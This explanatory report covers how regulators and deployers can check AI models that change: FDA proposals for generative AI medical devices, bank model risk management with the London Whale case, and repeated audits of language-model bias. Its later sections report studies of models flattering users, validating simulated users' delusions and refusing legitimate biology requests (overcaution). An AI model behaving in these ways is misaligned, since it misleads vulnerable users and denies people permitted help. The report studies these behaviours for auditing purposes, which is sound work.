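On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency asked 26 questions and proposed no policy. Covington notes that formal rules could be months or years away. For earlier AI devices, the agency also started with a discussion paper, in 2019, and issued the main guidance years later.

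The FDA has very little experience with devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares device applications, lists one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content, which may be why others don't count it.

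Under the approach in the discussion paper, makers would test the finished product as configured for users, not just the language model. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope and admitting uncertainty. Makers would then repeat the tests periodically, using the same thresholds the product met before sale. Repeating the tests could reveal a decline even if nobody had announced a change. This would work less well with public test questions, which can end up in a new model's training data and inflate its score, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

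The FDA also asks how a maker should detect and evaluate updates to a model it doesn't control. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes that range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before release, with a PCCP as one possibility. A maker could secure advance notice by contract and use technical checks in case the notice never comes. In 2024 Innolitics suggested to the FDA that a maker could run the same performance test every night. That would probably reveal a large change within a day or two, but, like the homework app's daily check, it could miss rare failures.

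To deal with secrecy, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file. The model's provider would give the agency confidential information, and with the provider's permission, a device maker could cite the file in its application without reading it. The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the provider's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

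A master file would save each device maker from obtaining the same trade secrets. But it would help reviewers more than device makers, who still couldn't see what had changed. It would also go out of date with the next release unless the provider kept it current. The FDA recognises that providers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices are probably a small part of most providers' business. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing providers that submit master files, but only if several comparable models are available.

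The FDA's most controversial idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale measures one fixed version in one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, who would save money under this approach, but its argument is strong for products whose underlying model may change within months.

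Recall data partly support both sides. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The evidence gathered before sale had clearly missed some problems, so it would make sense to watch new devices closely in their first year. But the recalls also suggest that patients had already been using faulty devices, which would happen more often if makers tested less before sale.

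Existing monitoring may not be good enough for regulators to rely on it more. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. The American Hospital Association also argued that there were gaps in monitoring after deployment, in its answer to an earlier FDA request, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*. Lenz says that the FDA has previously offered to accept later evidence in place of earlier evidence for other devices, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Some of the monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers.

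Whether monitoring can reasonably replace tests before sale depends on how quickly people would notice a failure and whether they could undo it. If an assistant sends an appointment reminder on the wrong day, staff will hear about it and can correct it. Missed emergencies are harder to notice. Suppose patients describe 2,000 emergencies a year to an assistant, and it misses one in 500, or four a year. If clinicians review a random 5% of conversations, there is an 81% chance that they won't see any of the four. For failures this serious and rare, monitoring should add to the tests before sale, not replace them.

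### A change plan for a hospital assistant

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an assistant for patients recovering from joint replacements. It answers questions using the hospital's leaflets and alerts a nurse if a patient may be in danger, for example from a blood clot. The vendor rents the language model from a provider. The FDA might well treat this assistant as a device, because it influences whether a patient gets urgent care. If it isn't a device, the hospital could put the same plan in its contract. The limits below are illustrative.

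| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The assistant answers recovery questions from adults in the 30 days after a hip or knee replacement, and alerts a nurse to possible emergencies. It never recommends a drug dose. |
| 2. Permitted changes around the model | The vendor may update leaflets, filters and instructions, provided the change adds no task, tool or patient group. |
| 3. Permitted model changes (**a next-generation model breaks this clause**) | The vendor may adopt another version of the same model if the provider confirms in writing that it comes from the same pre-training run and accepts the same types of input. |
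| 4. Test cases | Clinicians outside the development team write 600 emergencies, 1,000 routine questions and 1,000 attempts to obtain a dose. They prepare four such sets before launch. The provider agrees not to train on them. |
| 5. Limits for changes under clauses 2 and 3 | At most 12 of the 600 emergencies missed, and at most six of the 200 in each of three languages. The 95% interval must exclude a loss of more than two percentage points against the original version. Unneeded alerts for at most 80 of the 1,000 routine questions. No dose in any of the 1,000 attempts. |
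| 6. Failure | The vendor records the result and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test once, with a fresh set, if it can document a fault in the test itself. |
| 7. Unannounced changes | Every night the vendor tests 100 emergencies drawn at random from a separate pool. If the assistant misses more than five, the vendor runs the full test, and nurses read every conversation until it passes. |
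| 8. Notice | The provider gives 90 days' notice before it replaces or retires the model, and keeps the approved version available until then. The vendor tells ward staff about every change before release. |

IMVARIA could run version 1 of Fibresolve whenever it wanted, but the assistant's vendor may lose access to its original model within a year or so. The vendor should therefore run the original version on all four sets in clause 4 before launch and save the answers. It can then test each later version on questions it hasn't used for an earlier update, and still compare the answers with the original's. After four tests, counting any repeats under clause 6, the vendor will need new questions and probably a new baseline.

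Clause 5 limits unneeded alerts for the same reason that the homework app's rule limits unneeded crisis messages. If the assistant normally misses 1.5% of emergencies, the nightly check will raise a false alarm about once or twice a year, when the assistant misses more than five of 100 by chance. If an unannounced change raises the miss rate to 6%, the check will have a better than even chance of detecting it on any given night.

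A next-generation model comes from a new pre-training run, so the vendor can't adopt it under clause 3 even if it meets every limit in clause 5. Although the tests measure what matters most in a narrow product and the new model may well be safer, clinicians chose the limits with the current model's failures in mind. A new model might alert the nurse correctly but also persuade the patient that there is no hurry, and it would still pass under clause 5. The FDA would probably also find "any better model that passes" too vague for a list of specific changes.

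For the new application, the vendor could reuse the purpose, the limits, any unused test cases and its evidence about how nurses respond to alerts. It could rerun the tests and add a shadow deployment, in which the new model processes real conversations for several weeks but patients and nurses never see its answers. Clinicians would read those answers to look for problems that the limits don't cover.

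Clause 3 also works only if the provider is willing to say which models share a pre-training run. A provider that considered this a trade secret could confirm it to the FDA in a master file. Clause 8 would need some negotiation, since 90 days is longer than some providers' standard notice.

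## Checking changed models in banking

US banks change most of their models without asking anyone outside the bank, whereas medical device makers can get a regulator to approve their updates in advance. The banks' main safeguard is that people who didn't build the model check it and have the power to stop its use. This is part of model risk management, which banks apply to suppliers' models as well as their own.

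The main US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, from April 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

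### One credit model through a recalibration

In this example, a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow SR 26-2.

The bank lists the model in its inventory. SR 26-2 largely lets the bank decide what an entry contains, as long as it is enough to understand the risks. A useful entry gives the model's version, owner, approved purpose and known limitations, and names every system that uses its output. The bank's forecast of loan losses also uses the default estimates, so a change to the credit model will alter the forecast.

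The bank then ranks the model by materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose. The bank uses this model to decide on $200 million of loans a year and to help control its credit risk, so it checks the model thoroughly. A model that predicts queues at branches may need little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check that nobody has started using it for something important. This ranking is less suited to behavioural rules, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model that treats customers badly but costs the bank little could therefore rank too low.

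A year later, in a check that bankers call outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's estimates with what borrowers actually did. The model predicted 600 defaults among 20,000 loans, but there were 840, far too many to be due to chance. However, the borrowers it rated as riskier did default more often, so the developers propose to keep its ranking and raise its estimates by multiplying every applicant's odds of default by about 1.4. An estimate of 2% would become 2.8%, and one of 10% would become 13.5%.

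The proposal then goes through what SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge". The challengers need enough expertise to find the problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Here, a challenger asks where the extra defaults came from and groups the loans by how the borrowers found the bank.

| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults | Predicted after the proposed correction |
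|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a price-comparison website | 5,000 | 150 | 390 | 210 |
| All others | 15,000 | 450 | 450 | 630 |
| Total | 20,000 | 600 | 840 | 840 |

The correction would make the predicted total right, but the bank would still underestimate defaults among the website's customers. It would also overestimate them among everyone else, and so start refusing people who were likely to repay. The developers instead correct only the website group, multiplying its odds of default by about 2.7. The validators test this version on later loans that the developers didn't use.

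They must also check the decisions that depend on the estimates. The bank refuses any applicant whose estimated probability of default is above 5%. Under the new version, a website applicant can get a loan only if the old version would have estimated that probability at below about 1.9%. The bank may be happy with this stricter limit, but somebody should choose it deliberately and check whether the people newly refused are disproportionately from a group that credit discrimination law protects.

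Validation normally comes before first use. But if the bank is losing money on website loans every week, it may want the correction sooner, and SR 26-2 allows earlier use for urgent business needs. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and limit its use or monitor it more closely. It could use the unvalidated version only for website loans under $10,000 and have a loan officer decide the rest. SR 26-2 doesn't set an end date, and temporary arrangements tend to last, so the bank should set its own, say 90 days.

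After validation, the bank keeps monitoring the model. If it makes 1,200 website loans with an average estimated default risk of 3%, it should expect about 36 defaults in a year, and more than 48 would be a reason to re-examine the model. The bank also tracks missed first payments for an earlier warning. A model that is too strict can do very well on these checks, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

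### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase changed a risk model in January 2012 and got several of these steps badly wrong, although SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the case in detail, drawing on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 25 interviews. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion in excess deposits. Its London traders had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers are likely to default. Others in the market nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

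The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. If the daily VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the model predicts a larger loss on about one trading day in twenty. In January the office exceeded the bank's VaR limit four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which immediately halved the estimated risk, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The drop came from the change of model, since the traders hadn't sold half their position.

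Replacing the model wasn't wrong in itself, since people in the office believed the old one overstated the risk, and a bank should be able to fix a model that does. But the man who developed the new model did so at the request of the portfolio's manager and then operated it himself. According to a subcommittee passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the new model also included untested components and needed someone to upload trading data by hand every day. The OCC later called the way the bank had put the model into use "shocking".

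JPMorgan did have a separate group that reviewed models, but it approved the new one. The bank's own review, published in January 2013, found that the group had required only limited testing against past results. The group knew about the manual spreadsheets and accepted the office's promise to automate them, which the office didn't keep. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers when the developer had meant to divide by their average. This halved the result and probably lowered the VaR. The bank's review also found that some of the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

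The bank then left the VaR limit where it was. The limit had been tight under the old model but was loose under the new one, and the subcommittee found that the office used the extra room to take more risk. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The position lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The credit bank's 5% cut-off raises the same issue as the VaR limit, since a threshold on a model's output means something different once the model changes.

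Comparing the new model's estimates with daily results should have exposed the error fairly quickly. If losses follow a bell curve and the VaR is half what it should be, the loss will exceed it about one day in five, or four times in a month of 20 trading days when there should be one breach. But outcomes analysis needs results that the people being judged can't edit, and the traders were also hiding losses by misreporting the value of their contracts, which might have made the comparison look better than it should have.

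Another of the bank's risk models indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual figure, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result. The VaR model was therefore only part of the failure. Staff ignored several other limits during the same months. Better control of the VaR model might not have prevented the whole loss, but it would have kept the January warning in place while the position was still growing.

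The subcommittee recommended investigating any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk. AI operators could adopt this recommendation almost unchanged. If a new version of the homework app halves the number of recorded failures, the operator should check the grading before relaxing any safeguards, because the drop could come from faulty measurement rather than a better app.

### Guidance without penalties

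SR 26-2 keeps most of the older practices but has much less force. The agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from SR 11-7, which examiners had long treated almost as law. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break a law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way. They may therefore have to wait until poor control becomes dangerous, whereas an examiner under SR 11-7 could criticise a missing validation before anything went wrong.

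There was a case for loosening the old guidance. Davis Polk reports that many people found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. A bank that validates every minor model on a fixed schedule also has less time for the models that could hurt it. Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, which is better than using a fixed schedule. But a bank under commercial pressure, as JPMorgan's investment office was, can now skip validation and say that it wasn't required.

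A bank that uses a supplier's model may not receive its code, data or method. The agencies still consider validating such models sound practice, and the bank can use its own staff or hire someone to do it. The bank should try to understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and then keep comparing its output with the bank's own results. It should also document and evaluate any customisation. If the bank can't study the theory behind a model, it can compare the output with that of other models or use tools that help explain individual results.

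Banks can't pass the responsibility to the supplier either. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers to replace the 2023 version, which they now consider too detailed. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies extended the comment period in November, so the 2023 version still applies.

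### Generative AI falls outside SR 26-2

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) from SR 26-2 because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI are still covered, so the credit model would be in scope even if it used machine learning, but a language model that summarises loan applications would not. Under a footnote, banks' existing risk management and governance practices should guide the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have done so by early December.

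By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. (The title is the US administration's current term for all AI.) The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. A sensible bank will presumably still read it to find out what examiners may ask.

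The framework is more useful for changing AI systems than its legal status suggests. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what the system is for, which data and tools it can reach, what it is allowed to do and when a person must step in. The bank may also reassess the risk of each use after a material change. How often the bank checks the system, and how independent those checks are, can depend on how fast the system changes and whether it relies on a supplier's continuously updated model. Almost every item is something a bank "may" do, and "material change" is as open to argument as "substantial modification" is in the EU.

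The OCC also suggests ranking uses by their possible consequences, how much the system may do by itself and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's list of factors includes the effect on customers and whether an action can be reversed, which makes this ranking better for behavioural rules than SR 26-2's. The payment agent wouldn't count as a model under SR 26-2, whose definition excludes deterministic, rule-based software.

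In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some state attorneys general want to go further and have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

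Detailed rules for agents could be out of date within months, as the agencies say, but SR 26-2 consists of general principles that no bank has to follow. Most of them would apply to a language model without rewriting. Including generative AI would have added little work for banks and given their model reviewers stronger grounds for checking it.

Britain and Canada didn't make this exclusion. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in 2023. Since May 2024, SS1/23 has applied to banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The authority expects each bank to put a named senior manager in charge of model risk and to validate suppliers' models to the same standards as its own. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output, which would seem to cover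 a language model's text, whereas SR 26-2 requires "quantitative estimates".

Canada's Guideline E-23, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, and it also covers models that an institution gets from outside. Neither SS1/23 nor E-23 is a statute, but both set out what regulators expect of banks, and neither includes an assurance like SR 26-2's that banks won't be criticised for ignoring the guidance. A bank that uses the same language model to summarise loan files in New York, London and Toronto may therefore have to validate it for its British and Canadian regulators but not its American one. It would probably run one validation process for all three offices.

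### Using these methods for language models

The inventory transfers well, provided each entry describes a use and not just a model. One bank might use the same hosted model to sort complaints, draft letters and summarise loan files, with different instructions and different consequences if it goes wrong. When the provider announces a replacement, the bank can see from the inventory which uses to check and in what order. The inventory also shows how much of the bank depends on one supplier. SR 26-2 asks banks to consider this kind of shared dependence across models, and it matters more with language models because one faulty update could affect many uses at once.

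An independent challenger doesn't need access to the model's weights. They can ask why the bank trusts the summaries, give the system a loan file that discloses a bankruptcy only on page 60, and check whether the summary mentions it. Most of all, the challenger needs the authority to keep the old version running or switch the feature off. Small companies may have nobody to spare for this job, but they can at least require approval from someone other than the person who wants the upgrade.

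Limits on use may be the most valuable thing to borrow, because providers retire models on their own schedule and a deployer will sometimes have to switch before it has finished checking. For the first two months after a switch, the bank could have staff read the whole file for any loan above $50,000 and for a random tenth of the rest. It would lift the limit only when the validators had finished. The homework app's operator could send every conversation with signs of risk to a trained person until the new version had passed. The extra review costs money, which gives the company a reason to finish the validation.

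Monitoring by the deployer also carries over to language models, but they usually lack the clear outcomes that make it effective in lending. A borrower repays or defaults, and neither the developer nor the validator can dispute which happened. No later event proves that a summary was fair or that a letter had the right tone. Some uses do produce something close to an outcome. Investigators eventually confirm or dismiss a fraud alert, and a customer whose complaint went to the wrong team will often write again. For other uses, the bank has to ask people to grade a sample, and graders disagree and get tired. If it uses an AI model as the grader, that model needs its own entry in the bank's model inventory.

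Even where outcomes exist, they may come too late. If a bank began using Claude Fable 5 to assess loan applications in September 2026, it would have its first full year of defaults in September 2027, three months after Anthropic's guarantee for the model runs out. The bank would then know how well Fable 5 had worked, but would have to decide how much of that evidence applied to its replacement. Traditional credit models often stay in use for years, so their results are usually still relevant when they arrive.

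The bank also can't examine a language model's design as SR 26-2 describes for ordinary models. A credit model might use 20 inputs, and a validator can ask why each is there and whether its effect makes sense. Nobody can do that with the billions of weights in a language model. The bank can run two suppliers' models on the same files and have a person read the cases where they disagree, which is a version of the comparison that JPMorgan's risk manager dismissed. This check will miss mistakes that both models make, and models trained on much the same internet text probably share quite a few.

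## What repeated bias audits found after a year

A bank that replaces its language model has to decide how much of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one. Researchers can study this by running an unchanged test on successive versions, but few have done so for a year or more. Facchini ran the same bias test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, on ten models from five providers.

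### A start-up pitch sent 248,400 times

In the test, a language model plays a venture capitalist. The prompt describes a start-up seeking money to expand an AI language-learning tool, and gives the founder's name and university. The model has to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

Facchini kept this pitch fixed and changed only the founder. The 36 names, half of them women's, came from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had studied either at a famous university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model. Facchini sent 21,600 requests in September 2025, 32,400 a year later and 194,400 in October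 2026, when the test also covered five other business ideas.

An investor may have good reasons to prefer Harvard graduates, and Facchini doesn't call the preference unfair. The experiment tests whether a 2025 measurement of that preference would still be accurate later.

Facchini measures the preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual amounts typically vary). In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from the famous universities €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the offers followed a bell curve, a random founder from a famous university would get more than a random founder from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

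The table shows d for the language-learning pitch. A refusal to invest counts as an offer of zero.

| Provider | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-4.1: 0.37. GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-4.1: 0.38. GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4 Pro: 0.77 | V4 Pro: 0.84 |
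| Mistral | Large 2411: 0.23 | Large 2512: 0.51 | Large 2512: 0.57 |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

All 16 runs favoured the famous universities. The preference mostly held when the business changed. In October, six models each judged six start-ups, including a bookkeeping tool and a physiotherapy app, and favoured the famous universities in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed practically no preference when the start-up monitored energy use in buildings.

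The size of the preference varied much more. For each of the other five models, the largest d across the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. That is more than GPT-4.1 changed in a year, so an auditor who rewrites the test question between two audits could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model. (Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order, so some of this variation may have come from changes during the run.)

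### The same model name a year later

Facchini tested four models in 2025. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route, and OpenAI will retire it before next September.

GPT-4.1's preference for famous universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model offered founders with French names more than those with White American names (d = 0.30), but by 2026 this difference had disappeared. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank by more than half.

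Any one of these changes could be due to chance. The fall to 0.37 is statistically significant if Facchini treats all 5,400 answers as separate evidence, but the answers involve only 36 names, and the change might not appear with others. When Facchini compares names instead, a change this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Facchini also tested nine effects, which makes a false positive more likely, and after a correction for this, none of the nine changes was individually significant.

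A joint test of all nine effects did find a difference (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. An auditor can be fairly confident that GPT-4.1's preferences had changed, but not about which ones. In a further breakdown, which Facchini treats as exploratory, the fall in the university preference was almost entirely in the United States. Harvard's advantage over Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed.

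Facchini repeated the test after five weeks to see how much a model's results vary over a short time. GPT-4.1's results hardly changed, which makes its change over the year look less like ordinary variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 also showed no significant change after correction. Fable 5.1 changed significantly, from 0.71 to 0.88, and the share of its answers offering exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%.

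GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but the drop wasn't significant when Facchini compared names, and the figure had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 within the September run. The lack of further repeats is probably the study's most important gap. Testing each model weekly would have cost more but made the one-year comparison much easier to interpret.

### When the provider replaces the model

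Facchini compared each of the four 2025 models with its provider's newer model. The pattern of preferences differed in all four pairs on the joint test, but every newer model still favoured the famous universities.

Between DeepSeek V3.1 and its successor, V4 Pro, the preference for founders from famous universities came to depend less on how much funding they got and more on whether they got any. V3.1 funded about 62% of founders from famous universities and 56% of the others, a gap of seven percentage points. V4 Pro funded about 91% and 57%, a gap of 33 points. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. But the average gap across all founders more than doubled, because V4 Pro turned down far more founders from the less famous universities than from the famous ones. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen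 by two-thirds.

Cohen's d can mislead too. Between Mistral's older and newer models, the gap in offers fell slightly, from about €24,000 to €20,000, but Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The newer model's offers varied far less, so a similar gap equalled more standard deviations. The gap in euros and the funding rate are better measures of what founders lose, while Cohen's d is more useful for judging how clearly the preference stands out from the other variation in the offers.

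Only the OpenAI pair had both models tested on the same day. The new OpenAI model's gap in euros was nearly twice as large as the old one's, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Facchini tested the other three originals a year before their successors. Those originals could have changed during the year, as GPT-4.1 did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the model. This may matter less to a deployer, which would be relying on an old finding about a different model whatever caused the difference.

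### Facchini's theory of why findings expire

Facchini argues that how long a finding stays valid depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A quirk from a faulty round of fine-tuning belongs to one model. Models from different providers, however, probably share a preference for famous universities, because they are trained on similar text, much of it reflecting investors who had that preference. A finding lasts if the auditor correctly identifies whether it applies to one model or the class, and if the organisation relying on it controls when the model changes, which the deployer of a hosted model does not.

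On this theory, the 2025 audits measured a real preference shared by a class of models, but recorded it as a fact about particular models that the providers could replace. Facchini calls the theory "evidence anchoring" and suggests two remedies. Auditors could test a whole class of models, including successors, or regulators could give deployers more control through stable versions, advance notice and a record of which version answered.

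The theory is sensible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Facchini acknowledges forming it after collecting the first two rounds of data. The only prediction fixed before its data came in was that the preference would appear with every pitch. That prediction was about whether the preference held across businesses rather than across years, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results didn't fully support it. Facchini also chose famous universities because the study needed a large bias that was present in every model, so it can't show how often biases persist in general. The extra money for French names was a smaller effect, and it disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year.

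Auditors also can't use the theory to predict whether a class of models shares a bias. Someone has to test several models to find out, and the next model may still be an exception. Even a successful audit of the class would mostly establish the direction of the bias, which is of limited help to a regulator whose rule sets a numerical limit.

### Repeated tests of bias and political slant

Other researchers' results are a useful check because they didn't choose their measures with this theory in mind. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of models from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of eight percentage points from one generation to the next, while chance alone would have produced a change of about two points under the paper's assumptions. Almost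 half of the changes were for the worse.

Qwen's score on one set of questions about social bias rose from 41% to 65%, then fell to 43%. A buyer who assumed the next model would also score 65% would have overrated it by 22 points. All 12 models were downloadable, so the researchers could identify exactly which version they had tested. But the models were small and most of the benchmarks had been modified, so the eight-point average may not apply to the large hosted models that most companies use.

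*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found a similar lack of steady progress in OpenAI's models. It measured bias by name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation in people invented by five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Bias often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 after falling in an earlier model.

Political slant has been steadier. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire with scales from −10 to 10, and found that GPT-3.5 scored −6.6 on economics and −6.1 on social questions. GPT-4 scored −5.4 and −4.7, still left-wing and libertarian but slightly less so. Later models appear to have moved a little further right. Nogueira and colleagues found a small drift in that direction in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks, often when a new model came out.

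*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) summarises that result and reports much more frequent measurements. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. All five ranked the four administrations in the same order throughout. For most configurations, scores given 25 days apart differed by about half a point, which was less than the difference between chatbots from different companies.

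Mistral's scores moved by about a point, mostly because the company changed its chat service in the middle of the month. Vasilyev found two other changes. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave a later training cutoff date, and its scores shifted on the same days. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes. The ranking of presidents stayed the same through all three, so a finding about the direction of bias would have held.

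### Flattery and refusals

Flattery also seems to be common to the whole class of models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave users more reasons in favour of their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The amount of flattery can still vary between generations. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored flattery in Google's Gemini Flash models on a scale from 1 (none) to 5. The score rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.71 in 2.5, then fell to 1.53 in 3.0.

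Keough's scores come from one of the Gemini models tested, and four of the five people who checked them were Keough and members of his family. The rise in version 2.5 is probably real, since it was large and consistent, but the exact figures are less reliable. Instructions affected the scores even more than the model generation did. Across all the models, telling them to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16. A deployer could therefore change its flattery score more by adding or dropping such an instruction than the provider does by releasing a new model.

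*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest reversal, in tests of how OpenAI's models responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Harmful responses included flattery and treating a delusion as true, while helpful ones included disagreeing and suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October, helpful behaviour under the same name outweighed harmful by a similar margin.

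That name was an alias, so OpenAI may simply have put a different model behind it. A different researcher ran the August test, and the comparison covers only 14 conversations at each date. Still, a reversal this large would be hard to explain by chance, and the results for GPT-4o stayed about the same between the two dates. How long a finding stays true depends partly on how the auditor words it. "This model does more harm than good in such conversations" had become false by October, but "this model flatters its users" would probably have lasted, because GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply when the researchers tested it in ChatGPT.

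Refusals have been less predictable. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent the same 141 biology requests to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost alike, but 4.7 refused more legitimate requests without getting better at detecting risky ones. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests a filter around the model may have produced them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

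Refusals can also disappear between releases. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes two models that sometimes or always refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim about human genetics. The next release of each model rated it. One of the two had refused all 15 times through one interface and never through the other, so the finding depended on the interface even on a single day.

Not all of these studies can separate a small change from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several such comparisons, including Kirgis and colleagues', and notes that none gives the resolution of its measurements. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether "no change" means the model stayed the same or the test was too coarse to detect a change. Facchini's study does report the smallest change it could reliably detect for each effect.

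### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

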